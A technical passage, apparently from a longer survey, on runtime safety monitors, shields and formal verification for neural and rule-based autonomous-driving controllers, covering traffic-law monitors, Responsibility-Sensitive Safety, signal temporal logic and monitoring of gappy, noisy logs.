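As in the Go test for Autoware, the last formula adds the distance covered before the next decision, *s* = *vT* + *aT*²/2, to the braking distance from the new speed. That braking distance is (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*), which equals *v*²/(2*b*) + (*a*/*b*)*s*.

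Comparing the cars' current positions and their stopping positions is enough. In the worst case, the front car brakes at least as hard as the controlled car, so the distance between them is smallest either now or when both have stopped.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with *b* = 4, *B* = 5, *L* = 5 metres and *T* = 1 second, and the front car is 40 metres ahead. If the front car brakes fully, it travels another 40 metres and stops 80 metres from the controlled car's current position. The controlled car must therefore stop within 75 metres.

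If it accelerates at 5 m/s², it covers 22.5 metres in the next second and reaches 25 m/s. Braking from there takes 78.1 metres, so *S* is 100.6 and the command fails. The table compares this with the other two commands.

| Command | *a* (m/s²) | *S* (m) | *d* must exceed (m) | Verdict at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −4 | 50.0 | 15.0 | pass |
| Hold speed | 0 | 70.0 | 35.0 | pass |
| Accelerate | 5 | 100.6 | 65.6 | **fail** |

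Every command that passes the monitor leaves the car able to stop in time if it brakes at the next decision, so braking is always available as a fallback.

### Overriding the network or restricting its choice

The network scores three actions (braking, holding speed and accelerating), and the surrounding software carries out the one with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a controller of this form takes only steps that the general model allows, so the theorem still applies. They then generated the monitor with ModelPlex and simplified it. In the simplified formula, braking always passes, while holding speed and accelerating must satisfy the inequality above.

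Suppose the network in the worked example scores accelerating at 0.5, holding speed at 0.4 and braking at 0.1. A VeriPhy-style monitor rejects the acceleration and sends the fallback, so the car brakes. This is more cautious than necessary, because the network's second choice, holding speed, would have passed.

Shielding removes the forbidden actions before the network chooses, so the car holds its speed. Some authors also use "shielding" for overriding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) introduced a version based on dL proofs, called Justified Speculative Control. It is designed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, and it works during and after training.

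Before each decision, a ModelPlex model monitor checks whether the last step fits the model. If it does, the learner may choose only among actions that pass the controller monitor. If it doesn't, the learner may choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. Fulton and Platzer proved that the learner never reaches an unsafe state as long as the surroundings behave as the model predicts.

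The method was tested on a simulated cruise control with a simple learning algorithm. After 100,000 training steps, the learned controller was run from each of 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. It crashed from 82% of these states without the shield and from none with it. However, the shielded controller braked so much that it lost the car ahead from 96% of the states. It followed the car steadily from only 473 states, compared with 72 for the unshielded controller.

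In another test, the simulator broke the model's assumptions by moving the cars closer together with a probability of 5%. The shielded controllers crashed when started in 3 to 7 of the starting states, depending on how long they were trained, and the unshielded ones in more than 10,500. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model. This made little difference at 5%, but at 50% it reduced the crashes from 41 to 34.

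### Verifying the network before it drives

The same formula can also show whether the network needs a monitor at all. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, call their method VerSAILLE. It looks for a state in which

the proof's invariant holds, and the network's command fails the controller monitor.

The state in the worked example is such a counterexample, because the car can still avoid a crash but the network commands acceleration. If no such state exists, the safety theorem holds with the network in place of the model's controller, and the car can drive without a monitor. This is especially useful where engineers have no obvious fallback.

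Existing tools for checking networks accept only linear conditions, but safeBack contains squared speeds. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote NCubeV, which encloses the curved conditions between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing checker. The approximation can produce false counterexamples, so NCubeV checks each counterexample against the exact formula.

This exact comparison is feasible because the networks use ReLU neurons, which output either zero or their input. Such a network divides its inputs into many regions and is linear within each. NCubeV can therefore list every region that contains a real counterexample. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

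Teuber and colleagues applied it to networks of 270 neurons each that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. They assumed the other aircraft flies level and split the problem into eight cases according to the previous advice. NCubeV proved two of the cases safe, each in under half an hour. In each of the other six, it found between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one counterexample, the network first advised a climb and then a descent, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

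### Safe in ordinary traffic, unsafe behind a braking car

Prebet and colleagues trained their first highway network with mostly standard simulator settings, in which the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Researchers developed that model to study traffic jams, and its cars rarely brake hard. They then tested the network alone, with an overriding monitor, and with a shield, in 1,000 runs that all began in states satisfying the invariant.

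They repeated the tests with a front car that braked as hard as it could, while the controlled car could brake only at the guaranteed minimum. The table's figures for ordinary traffic come from Prebet and colleagues' conference slides, and the rest come from the paper. The reward is the score that the network learned to maximise.

| Front car | Controller | Mean reward | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
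| Ordinary traffic | Network alone | 17.63 | 0% |
| | With monitor | 16.72 | 0% |
| | With shield | 17.63 | 0% |
| Emergency braking | Network alone | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| | With monitor | 16.47 | 0% |
| | With shield | 16.47 | 0% |

The problem did not appear in the runs in ordinary traffic. The network had never needed to prepare for a front car that brakes hard, and during training its own brakes had always worked at full strength. In the worked example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops from 20 m/s in 40 metres, but at 4 m/s² it needs 50. A network that has learned to rely on the stronger brakes starts braking 10 metres too late.

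In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5%, while the shield did not reduce it. This is consistent with the shield's ability to hold the car's speed where the monitor makes it brake. The shielded car held its speed in 6.3% of time steps, and the monitored car never did. The rewards were equal behind a braking car, probably because braking was usually the only safe action left.

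### A better network with no crashes in testing

The team trained a second network with more frequent dangerous situations. At least 80% of the starting states satisfied the invariant, and each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in every control cycle. The team also made the network much smaller to speed up verification, and set *b* and *B* both to 5 m/s². In 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, the network's car never crashed.

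NCubeV nevertheless found thousands of counterexample regions for both networks. Prebet and colleagues ran simulations from a representative state in these regions to see whether crashes followed.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 2 layers of 16 neurons |
| Cars covered by the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
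| Crashes found, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found, emergency braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Not every counterexample leads to a crash, because the monitor accounts for the worst the front car could do. The first network crashed 538 times in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented each of these crashes.

These numbers don't show that the second network was worse, because the two checks covered different numbers of cars and made different assumptions about the brakes. The number of regions also depends on how finely a network divides its inputs, and it doesn't measure how likely a crash is on the road.

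Completing 1,000 runs without a crash is only limited evidence that the controller is safe. If the true crash rate were 0.3%, 1,000 runs would still have about a 5% chance of producing no crash. The runs also provide little or no evidence about starting states that the test rarely or never selects, which the verifier also searches. The team suspects that the simulator draws its starting states from only a small part of those the specification allows.

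The theorem covers only one other car, but the network also receives the positions and speeds of up to three more. To check the network with two to five cars, Prebet and colleagues therefore assumed that each of these additional cars drives faster than the car behind it. A safe verdict would not have covered a queue in which a car further ahead is slower.

### When the simulator doesn't match the model

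The proof follows the written specification of the case study, but the highway-env simulator behaves differently in several ways. In the specification, the brake action always slows a moving car. In the simulator, as configured for the supplied networks, the brake action lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the brake action lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. Similarly, the "faster" action can make the car brake.

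The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the supplied networks, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own, using another setting in which the actions set the acceleration directly.

Justified Speculative Control allows every action when the model monitor's check on the surroundings fails. The simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would have been inactive in most states. The team therefore replaced the model monitor with a weaker check of whether the current state satisfies the invariant. They had to loosen even this check because the simulator sometimes produces speeds below zero or above *V*.

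With the weaker check, the shield stays active, but nothing tests whether the cars have moved as the theorem assumes. The paper's claim that the monitor and the shield provably avoid the crashes is true in the model, but the absence of crashes in the simulator is an experimental result.

The second network's counterexamples included 181 simulations with ordinary traffic and 40 with emergency braking in which the car crashed even when it braked immediately. The theorem rules out such crashes. They occurred because the simulator, Highway-env, moves each car in small time steps instead of solving the equations of motion exactly.

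If each time step uses the speed at its start, a braking car travels slightly too far. At ten steps per second, a car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² stops after 41 metres instead of 40, while at 100 steps per second the error is only 10 centimetres. When the front car is slower, its error is smaller than the rear car's, so the calculated distance between them is too short. With smaller steps, the crashes under immediate braking disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network caused remained.

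Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as it stands, isn't a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They also ask whether they should have changed the model instead of the simulator's settings. The written specification supported changing the settings, but many projects have none. In those projects, a person would have to decide whether a disagreement between the model and the simulator comes from an error in the proof's assumptions or in the test.

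### Other shields for learned drivers

*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* (Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, 2025), another entry to the same case study, keeps the supplied networks and puts an enforcer between the network and the car. The enforcer replaces the network's action with "slower" when the gap falls below the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance, which the next section explains. Some versions also speed the car up when the gap is large, or move it to the right-hand lane when that lane is free.

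Without the enforcer, 210 of 400 runs ended in a crash, compared with 1 of 800 with it. But 200 of the 210 crashes came from networks whose training had rewarded collisions. The ordinary networks crashed 10 times without the enforcer, all on the three-lane road, and never crashed with it.

The only crash with the enforcer happened on the three-lane road with one decision per second. The simulator lists only the four nearest cars ahead, so if cars in other lanes fill the list, a car in the same lane can be missing from it. In this crash, the car ahead appeared in the list only when the controlled car was overtaking another, too late to avoid a collision. No crash occurred in 100 runs with the same network and two decisions per second.

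An enforcer can also take over much of the driving. In the three-lane tests, it changed about half of all actions. On the single-lane road, the most cautious version reduced an ordinary network's average distance in 100 seconds from 970 metres to 80. The version that also speeds the car up raised the distance to 1,440 metres, but it changed 40% of the network's actions.

Bombarda and colleagues verified that their enforcer selects the right action for each gap. Unlike the KeYmaera X proof, this check doesn't include the cars' motion, so the argument that slowing down prevents a collision depends on the distance formula.

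*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler rule in the same simulator. Its shield enforces a distance of 20 metres on roads with two or three lanes, while the controlled car drives at 20 to 29 m/s. Computing the shield took between 0.1 and 50 seconds, and the method summarises it as small decision trees that a person can read. But a fixed distance doesn't adapt to the cars' speeds or braking strength. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a car 20 metres behind another is only allowed to brake.

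The opposite approach lets the rule adapt during the drive. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also uses dL, but its models can contain unknown functions with adjustable bounds. The safety proof covers all permitted bounds in advance, and the controller refines the bounds at run time. For a car, a bound on braking strength might start low and rise as measurements show that the brakes are stronger than assumed, which would allow shorter gaps.

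All of these shields need a description of how the vehicle and its surroundings behave. *RECREG* (2026) reduces that requirement for reinforcement learning in general. In one mode, the program estimates how dangerous each action is directly from experience, without a model. The version for deep neural networks replaces the description with a learned model that predicts future states, and its safety guarantee holds only if that model is correctly calibrated.

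## Monitors written from traffic rules and robot requirements

The monitors in the previous sections check conditions that come from a proof about a vehicle and its controller. More often, engineers write the condition from a traffic law or a list of requirements and check the vehicle's behavior against it. No theorem links such a rule to the controller. Proofs can still help make the rule precise, because traffic laws leave out many of the numbers a program needs.

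### Turning "a safe distance" into a number

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, defines a safe distance as one that avoids a collision if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop, but it doesn't specify that distance in metres. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff derived the distance in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

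They assume that both vehicles start to brake at the same moment and slow down at constant rates until they stop. Let *v*_r and *b*_r be the speed and braking rate of the rear vehicle, and *v*_f and *b*_f those of the front one. Their checker works as follows:

- If the gap exceeds *v*_r²/(2*b*_r), it is safe, because the rear vehicle stops before it reaches the place where the front one began to brake.
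- Otherwise, if the rear vehicle is faster, brakes harder and stops sooner, the gap must exceed (*v*_r − *v*_f)²/(2(*b*_r − *b*_f)).
- In all remaining cases, the gap must exceed *v*_r²/(2*b*_r) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_f), so that the rear vehicle stops behind the front one.

The middle case is easy to overlook. Suppose the rear car drives at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car needs 56.25 metres to stop, and the front car needs 50. With a gap of 10 metres, the cars would collide after 1.4 seconds, while both were still moving, even though the rear car's stopping point is 3.75 metres behind the front car's. The checker requires 12.5 metres here and rejects the gap. The highway network's safeBack test doesn't need this case because it assumes that the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one.

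Rizaldi and colleagues proved that the checker accepts a gap exactly when the two vehicles in this model don't collide. They then used Isabelle to generate an executable program from the definitions.

They ran the checker on 45 minutes of recorded traffic from a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. The recordings give each vehicle's position and speed ten times a second but don't include braking strength, so the team assumed full braking on a dry road, which is 7.84 m/s² for a car. The checker accepted 99.74% of 3.9 million data points, at about 43 microseconds per point. At the remaining 10,000 or so points, a collision would have been certain if both vehicles had braked fully from that moment.

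The share of safe gaps is high largely because of the assumption of an instant reaction. Two cars with the same speed and brakes need the same distance to stop, so the checker accepts any gap between them, even half a metre. A driver who takes one second to react at 100 km/h travels 28 metres before braking.

### German overtaking rules

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, added a reaction time to the proof and extended the method to the German rules on overtaking. They wrote the rules in linear temporal logic, which combines true-or-false statements with words such as "always", and defined each statement in terms of positions and speeds. For example, overtaking begins when the car first touches the lane divider and ends when it is completely back in its original lane.

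The table shows the three rules and the monitor's verdicts on a simulated overtaking manoeuvre from an automated planner. The team didn't test this monitor on recorded traffic.

| Traffic law | Formula, in words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moving left must not endanger anyone behind. | Whenever the car is moving left to overtake, it has a safe distance to the vehicle behind. | pass |
| The driver must return to the right lane as soon as possible. | The car starts to return exactly when the distance is large enough. | **fail** |
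| Overtaking must not obstruct the slower vehicle. | Whenever the car is moving back, it has a safe distance to the vehicle behind. | pass |

The car failed the second rule because at some point it could have returned safely but didn't start to. The formula is stricter than the law. Even a driver who returned promptly would fail it, because "starts to return" is true only at one moment and the distance usually stays large enough after that. When the team required only that the car return at a safe distance, the manoeuvre passed.

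A proof in Isabelle shows that the program evaluates the formula correctly, but a person has to judge whether the formula expresses the law. The proof also doesn't cover the ordinary floating-point numbers used in the test.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that a car can follow so as never to cause an accident, although other drivers may still hit it. Its distance rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at *a* for a response time ρ before braking at *b*_min, while the front car brakes at *b*_max. The minimum gap is

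*v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max),

or zero if this is negative. Like safeBack, the formula adds the distance covered before braking to the rear car's braking distance and subtracts the front car's.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses ρ = 0.6 seconds, *a* = 5, *b*_min = 6 and *b*_max = 8 m/s² for recordings of German motorways. If both cars drive at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, the rear car covers 17.6 metres before it brakes and 78.9 metres while braking. The front car needs 48.2 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is 48.3 metres. This is close to the 50 metres given by a German rule of thumb, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h. The value of *b*_min was chosen to get this match.

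Other reasonable values give very different distances. In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) assumed weaker brakes for the rear car and stronger brakes for the front car, and also tried a longer response time.

| ρ (s) | *a* (m/s²) | *b*_min (m/s²) | *b*_max (m/s²) | Minimum gap at 100 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
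| 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 10 | 92 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4 | 10 | 216 |

Two monitors can therefore both implement RSS correctly and disagree about most of the cars on a motorway.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for rules about measured quantities. Besides a pass or fail result, it supports a numerical score, called robustness, that shows how close a car came to breaking a rule. The score is positive when the trace satisfies the rule and negative when the trace violates it.

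The score of a simple comparison is its margin. If the rule requires a gap of at least 48 metres and the gap is 51, the score is 3. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" takes the highest. Both time words can have a limit, such as "within one second".

Here are four samples, taken one second apart, with the required gap fixed at 48 metres. The last column gives the score for having a sufficient gap now or at the next sample.

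| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Score now | Score within one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 49 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 47 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 50 | 2 | at least 2 |

The rule "the gap is always at least 48 metres" has a score of −1, the lowest value in the third column, so the trace violates it by one metre. The rule "whenever the gap is too short, it is long enough again within one second" has a score of 1, the lowest value in the last column, so the trace satisfies it. Rizaldi and colleagues point out that a time limit of this kind would also make the German overtaking rule more realistic.

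The score is harder to interpret when a rule combines different quantities. If one part of a rule has a margin of 2 metres and another a margin of 1 m/s, "and" returns the smaller number, 1, although the speed may be the less urgent problem. Measuring speed in km/h would make the second margin 3.6 and change the score to 2.

### How often recorded traffic breaks the rules

Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote the RSS rules in STL and checked them on 29 recorded motorway scenes. Under RSS, once the gap becomes too short, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b*_min or harder until the distance is safe again. The rear car violates the rules if it fails to respond this way. The short gap alone isn't a violation, because another driver may have caused it by cutting in.

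In one scene, a car changed lanes and ended up about 20 metres ahead of another. The rear car should have been braking at 4 m/s² or more by 6.4 seconds into the recording. The score at that moment was −7, which implies that the rear car was accelerating at 3 m/s².

The scenes contained about 12,000 pairs of neighbouring cars. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, 5.9% of the pairs violated the rules, rising to 12.3% when the team added a rule for cars that were already too close when the recording began. Many of the violations came from braking too gently, and 4 m/s² is harder than most people brake unless they see an emergency.

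The choice of parameters mattered more than the added rule. In one busy scene, violations rose from 90 with a response time of 0.3 seconds to 204 with 0.5 seconds and 606 with 2 seconds. With more cautious assumptions about acceleration and braking, the counts for the same response times were 261, 583 and 902. Hekmatnejad and colleagues conclude that regulators have a role in setting these values.

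Studies of other rules also find frequent violations. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) reports that drivers in recorded traffic deviated from the German safe-distance rule by about 10% on average. *SinD 2.0* (2026) covers drone footage of signal-controlled intersections in several Chinese cities. At one intersection in Chongqing, the red-light running rate for motor vehicles was 18%. At another, 53% of motor vehicles crossed a solid line before entering the intersection. In Tianjin, 42% of bicycles and other non-motorised vehicles ran the red light. If a monitor or proof assumes that other road users obey the law, that assumption would often be false at these places.

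### Testing automated vehicles against the law

Automated vehicles also break traffic rules, partly because many learn from examples of driving rather than from the law. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) adds rules for 34 traffic signs to a driving simulator, along with a program for each rule that checks it during the drive. Further training on examples selected for the benchmark raised one planner's score from 5.9% to 72.3%.

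Writing such rules by hand takes a lot of expert work, and laws differ between places and change over time. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to derive driving requirements from 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. Their method first labels each provision with the situations where it applies, using a fixed list of 227 road features and conditions. This step found 95% of the correct labels, but about a quarter of the labels it assigned were wrong. Without the method, the same language model found as many correct labels, but about 80% of the labels it assigned were wrong. For example, it often assigned intersection or crosswalk labels to provisions that only mentioned traffic lights.

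The team then installed a monitor in the boots of automated cars at a Chinese competition. The cars drove on real roads while the test system added virtual traffic around them. Of the 20 driving systems, 85% crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. Experts confirmed the monitor's results.

These figures give the share of systems that committed a violation at least once in 15 scenarios that the team designed to provoke violations, so they don't measure how often the cars would break the law in ordinary traffic. The tests also show that a rule-based monitor can compare 20 different systems without access to their software.

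### REDriver: changing the plan before it breaks a rule

A monitor can also use the robustness score to correct a vehicle. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) does this for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform. As in Autoware, a planner sends a list of future positions and speeds to a controller, and REDriver sits between the two. It combines each plan with Apollo's predictions for traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars, and computes the plan's robustness score for a set of Chinese traffic laws written in STL.

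The paper gives an example rule for a car approaching a traffic light. If the light is red and the car is within 2 metres of the stop line, it must slow to below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds, unless it is turning right. The last column gives the score of the plan up to that time.

| Time (s) | Planned position (m) | Distance to stop line (m) | Predicted light | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44.00 | green | 42.00 |
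| 2 | 13.34 | 30.66 | yellow | 28.66 |
| 4 | 24.83 | 19.17 | yellow | 17.17 |
| 6 | 35.85 | 8.15 | yellow | 6.15 |
| 8 | 44.75 | −0.75 | red | 0 |

In every row but the last, the score is the distance to the stop line minus 2 metres. At 8 seconds the car would be past the line on red, and REDriver treats a score of zero as a violation.

REDriver acts when the score falls below a threshold θ, which is 10 in this example. It repairs the plan in three steps:

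1. It finds the earliest time at which the score is below θ, here 6 seconds.
2. It calculates how much the score would change with each quantity in the plan, such as speed or position. Minimum and maximum functions have corners where this rate isn't defined, so REDriver replaces them with smooth approximations.
3. It changes the quantity with the strongest effect. If the change lowers the score, REDriver halves it until the score rises.

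In the example, it moves the planned position at 6 seconds back from 35.85 to 28.15 metres, and the score up to that time rises from 6.15 to 13.85. Sun and colleagues prove that every such change increases the smoothed score.

The proof applies to the plan, which the car may be unable to follow. REDriver leaves the other positions unchanged, so the car would have to travel 16.6 metres between 6 and 8 seconds, at an average of 8.3 m/s, although the planned speeds at those times are only 5.1 and 3.9 m/s. The plan also still ends past the stop line. REDriver relies on Apollo to continually produce new plans, which REDriver can then repair. It treats the planner and the controller as black boxes, so it has no model of the car with which to rule out an impossible plan.

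Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in a simulator, using scenarios that earlier researchers had generated to make Apollo break the law. The table shows in how many of 100 runs the vehicle obeyed the traffic-light law at three types of junction.

| Junction | Apollo alone | θ = 0 | θ = 0.6 | θ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 98 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 91 | 35 |
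| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

REDriver often reacts too late with θ = 0. With θ = 1.0 it interferes too much, changing 17% to 52% of all plans compared with 3% to 8% at θ = 0.6, because many lawful plans have a score of exactly 1. The repairs had little effect at the T-junction, where heavy traffic often made Apollo issue a stop command, which overrides any plan.

At the other two junctions, the improvement came mainly from correcting Apollo's hesitation rather than dangerous driving. Apollo had failed to proceed on green, which also breaks the law. At the double-lined junction, REDriver reduced the average trip time from 71 to 45 seconds.

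Each check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, adding about 4% to 6% to Apollo's planning time. On average, the repairs moved the plan by less than a metre. REDriver also improved compliance with rules on lane changes and speed limits, but it couldn't enforce several others because the simulator lacked features such as fog lights. The method assumes accurate sensor data.

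### Where monitors sit in robot software

Autoware and many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs exchange messages on named channels. One program might publish the robot's position and another the commands for its motors. A monitor can be one more program that reads these messages. This requires no changes to the rest of the software, but the monitor can only report a violation.

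Alternatively, the monitor can receive each message first and decide whether to pass it on, as REDriver does with Apollo's plans. The monitor can then block a dangerous command, but this slightly delays every message, and a crash in the monitor can cut the robot's motors off from its controller. ROSRV and ROSMonitoring add monitors to ROS this way, though ROSMonitoring can also record violations without blocking messages.

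Other tools mainly evaluate the rules. *RTAMT* (2025) describes a library that computes STL robustness scores for robots and other physical systems. NASA's Copilot translates a description of the monitor into C code for embedded computers. R2U2 monitors drones and can run on a programmable chip separate from the flight computer, so it doesn't take processing time from the flight software.

The most detailed timing figures from a real vehicle come from *SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking rules that involve probabilities. It ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, inexpensive computer, in an autonomous vehicle and checked 60 rules during two hours on public roads. Data arrived 85 times a second, which left 11.76 milliseconds for each round of checks. The computer completed all 612,000 rounds on time and reported 23 violations. Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to this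 kind of monitoring.

Recent releases and papers suggest which tools are still in development. SENTIL appeared in May 2026 and the RTAMT paper in January 2025. The safe-distance proof, Rizaldi and Immler's *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (2026), has a February 2026 version in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library of Isabelle proofs.

All these tools need inputs such as a gap in metres, which a camera doesn't measure directly. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained to estimate robustness scores from images. The monitor predicts scores for a fixed set of simple conditions and combines them, so it can check any new rule made from those conditions without further training. The team used separate data to calculate an error margin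 that should hold with a chosen probability. On recorded Waymo drives, the margin held at least as often as intended.

### What a satisfied rule implies

A rule-based monitor doesn't need a model of the vehicle or a proof about its controller. The same safe-distance rule applies to a human driver, a neural network or Apollo, and it still applies after a software update. This makes such monitors practical for regulators and outside testers, who rarely see a manufacturer's code.

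However, rules can conflict, and a monitor that checks them separately will then report correct behaviour as a violation. *Responsibility sensitive safety*, Mobileye's own account of RSS, includes a rule for such cases. If an object suddenly appears in front of the car, the car should swerve into the next lane, even across a solid line, when this avoids a crash without causing another.

A pass also means only that the rule has held so far. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 10 metres from the stop line at a red light. It hasn't crossed the line, so it satisfies the rule against running a red light. But even if it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 14 metres to stop. The monitor will report the violation less than a second later, when no command can prevent it.

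Engineers can avoid this problem by including the stopping distance in the rule, as RSS does for the gap between cars. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the RSS distance is long enough for two cars in the same lane to avoid a collision if they respond as the rules require. Passing a check of this distance therefore shows that a car can still avoid a collision, but not that its controller will brake in time.

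## Gaps, noise and missing variables in logs

Most of the monitors described so far treat the log as an exact record of the drive. Real logs have gaps, errors and missing columns, which can hide a violation or cause a false alarm. In all the following examples, a car must stay at least 35 metres behind the car ahead.

Suppose the log has one row every two seconds, and two consecutive rows show a gap of 36 metres. If the follower was closing at 4 m/s at the first row and falling back at 4 m/s at the second, the gap could have shrunk to 34 metres in between and been too short for 1.4 seconds. A check of the two rows would miss this, even with linear interpolation between them.

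Noise matters most near the threshold. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres and reads 35.05 metres, the true gap is between 34.95 and 35.15 metres, so the row passes even though the car may have been too close.

Clocks can also be out of sync. If the gap column lags 0.2 seconds behind the others while the follower closes at 10 m/s, every logged gap is 2 metres too long. A true gap of 34 metres is logged as 36 and wrongly passes the check.

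Finally, the log may lack a variable that the condition needs. In the worked example for the neural highway driver, holding speed required a gap of 35 metres because both cars drove at 20 m/s. If the log omits the front car's speed, an engineer could estimate it from the follower's speed and the change in the gap. With gap readings 0.1 seconds apart and an error of up to 10 centimetres in each, the estimate can be off by 2 m/s. The formula requires 42.6 metres if the estimate is 18 m/s, but only 26.6 metres if it is 22 m/s. Readings one second apart reduce this error to 0.2 m/s, but they give only the average speed over that second. If the front car brakes at 5 m/s² throughout, its speed at the end of the second is 2.5 m/s below that average.

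### What could have happened between two rows

A limit on acceleration is often enough to rule out a violation between rows. If the relative acceleration of the two cars never exceeds *A*, then between readings τ seconds apart the gap can dip at most *A*τ²/8 below the straight line joining them. With *A* = 4 m/s², that is 2 metres for rows two seconds apart and 50 centimetres for rows one second apart. So if two exact readings one second apart are both 36 metres, the gap stayed above 35 metres between them.

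Ghosh and André (2024), in *Offline and Online Energy-Efficient Monitoring of Scattered Uncertain Logs*, developed this idea into an algorithm for logs with irregular and uncertain rows. It uses a bounding model, which must allow everything the real system can do and may allow more. Their bounding models are linear equations whose coefficients can vary within given ranges. Each row of the log gives a set of possible states, and the offline algorithm works through each pair of consecutive rows:

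1. Starting from the earlier row, it computes the set of states that the system could reach at each time step.
2. If one of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, it keeps the overlapping part.
3. It computes where the system could get from that part by the time of the later row.
4. If the result overlaps the states in the later row, it reports a possible violation. Otherwise, no run through that part of the unsafe region fits the log.

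Suppose the gap can change by at most 1 metre per step, and a row shows a gap of 37.5 to 37.7 metres. Three steps later, the gap could be as short as 34.5 metres, which is below the safe minimum of 35 metres. A gap below 35 metres could grow to at most 37 metres in another two steps. If the next row comes at that point and shows at least 37.5 metres, the algorithm rules the violation out. If it shows 36.5 metres, the algorithm reports a possible violation.

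Ghosh and André prove that the algorithm never misses a violation at a time step, as long as the bounding model is correct. It can raise false alarms because the computed sets are larger than necessary, and it doesn't cover motion between time steps. If timestamps are uncertain, the algorithm repeats the calculation for every possible pair of times.

The online monitor uses the same sets to schedule its readings. It needs no new data while the computed set stays outside the unsafe region. When the set touches that region, the monitor takes a reading at that step and, if the reading is safe, restarts the computation from that reading. The online monitor assumes exact timestamps.

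Both versions were tested on a simulated adaptive cruise control that had to keep the gap above 0.5 metres. In one test, with 40% of the time steps in the log, no computed set touched the unsafe region, and the offline analysis took 16.5 seconds. With 20% of the steps, some sets touched it, but the later steps of the algorithm ruled out a violation, and the analysis took 19.1 seconds.

Both the online and offline versions proved the same 2,000-step drive safe. The online version needed 50 readings, compared with 281 in the offline log, but took 124 seconds, compared with 29 for the offline version. At about 62 milliseconds per step on a laptop, the online version was too slow for Autoware's default control cycle of 30 milliseconds.

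The timing of the readings can matter more than their number. In a test with a model of anaesthesia, the offline version raised a false alarm on a log of 115 readings. The online version proved the same run safe with 84 because it took readings more often when the state was close to the limit.

Another test measured the effect of uncertain timestamps, using an aircraft that circled an object and sent its position over a network. With 7% of the steps logged, the algorithm proved the flight safe for maximum delays of 2 and 6 time units, but raised a false alarm when the maximum was 8.

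The logs in all these tests came from the bounding model itself, so the tests don't show what happens when a real vehicle departs from it. The algorithm doesn't check for such departures. In the example with the 1-metre steps, under the model, the gap could grow to at most 42.7 metres by the next row. If that row showed 45 metres, the model would be wrong, but the algorithm would still report the interval as safe, because the gap couldn't reach 45 metres from the unsafe region either.

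### Whether some true state explains the readings

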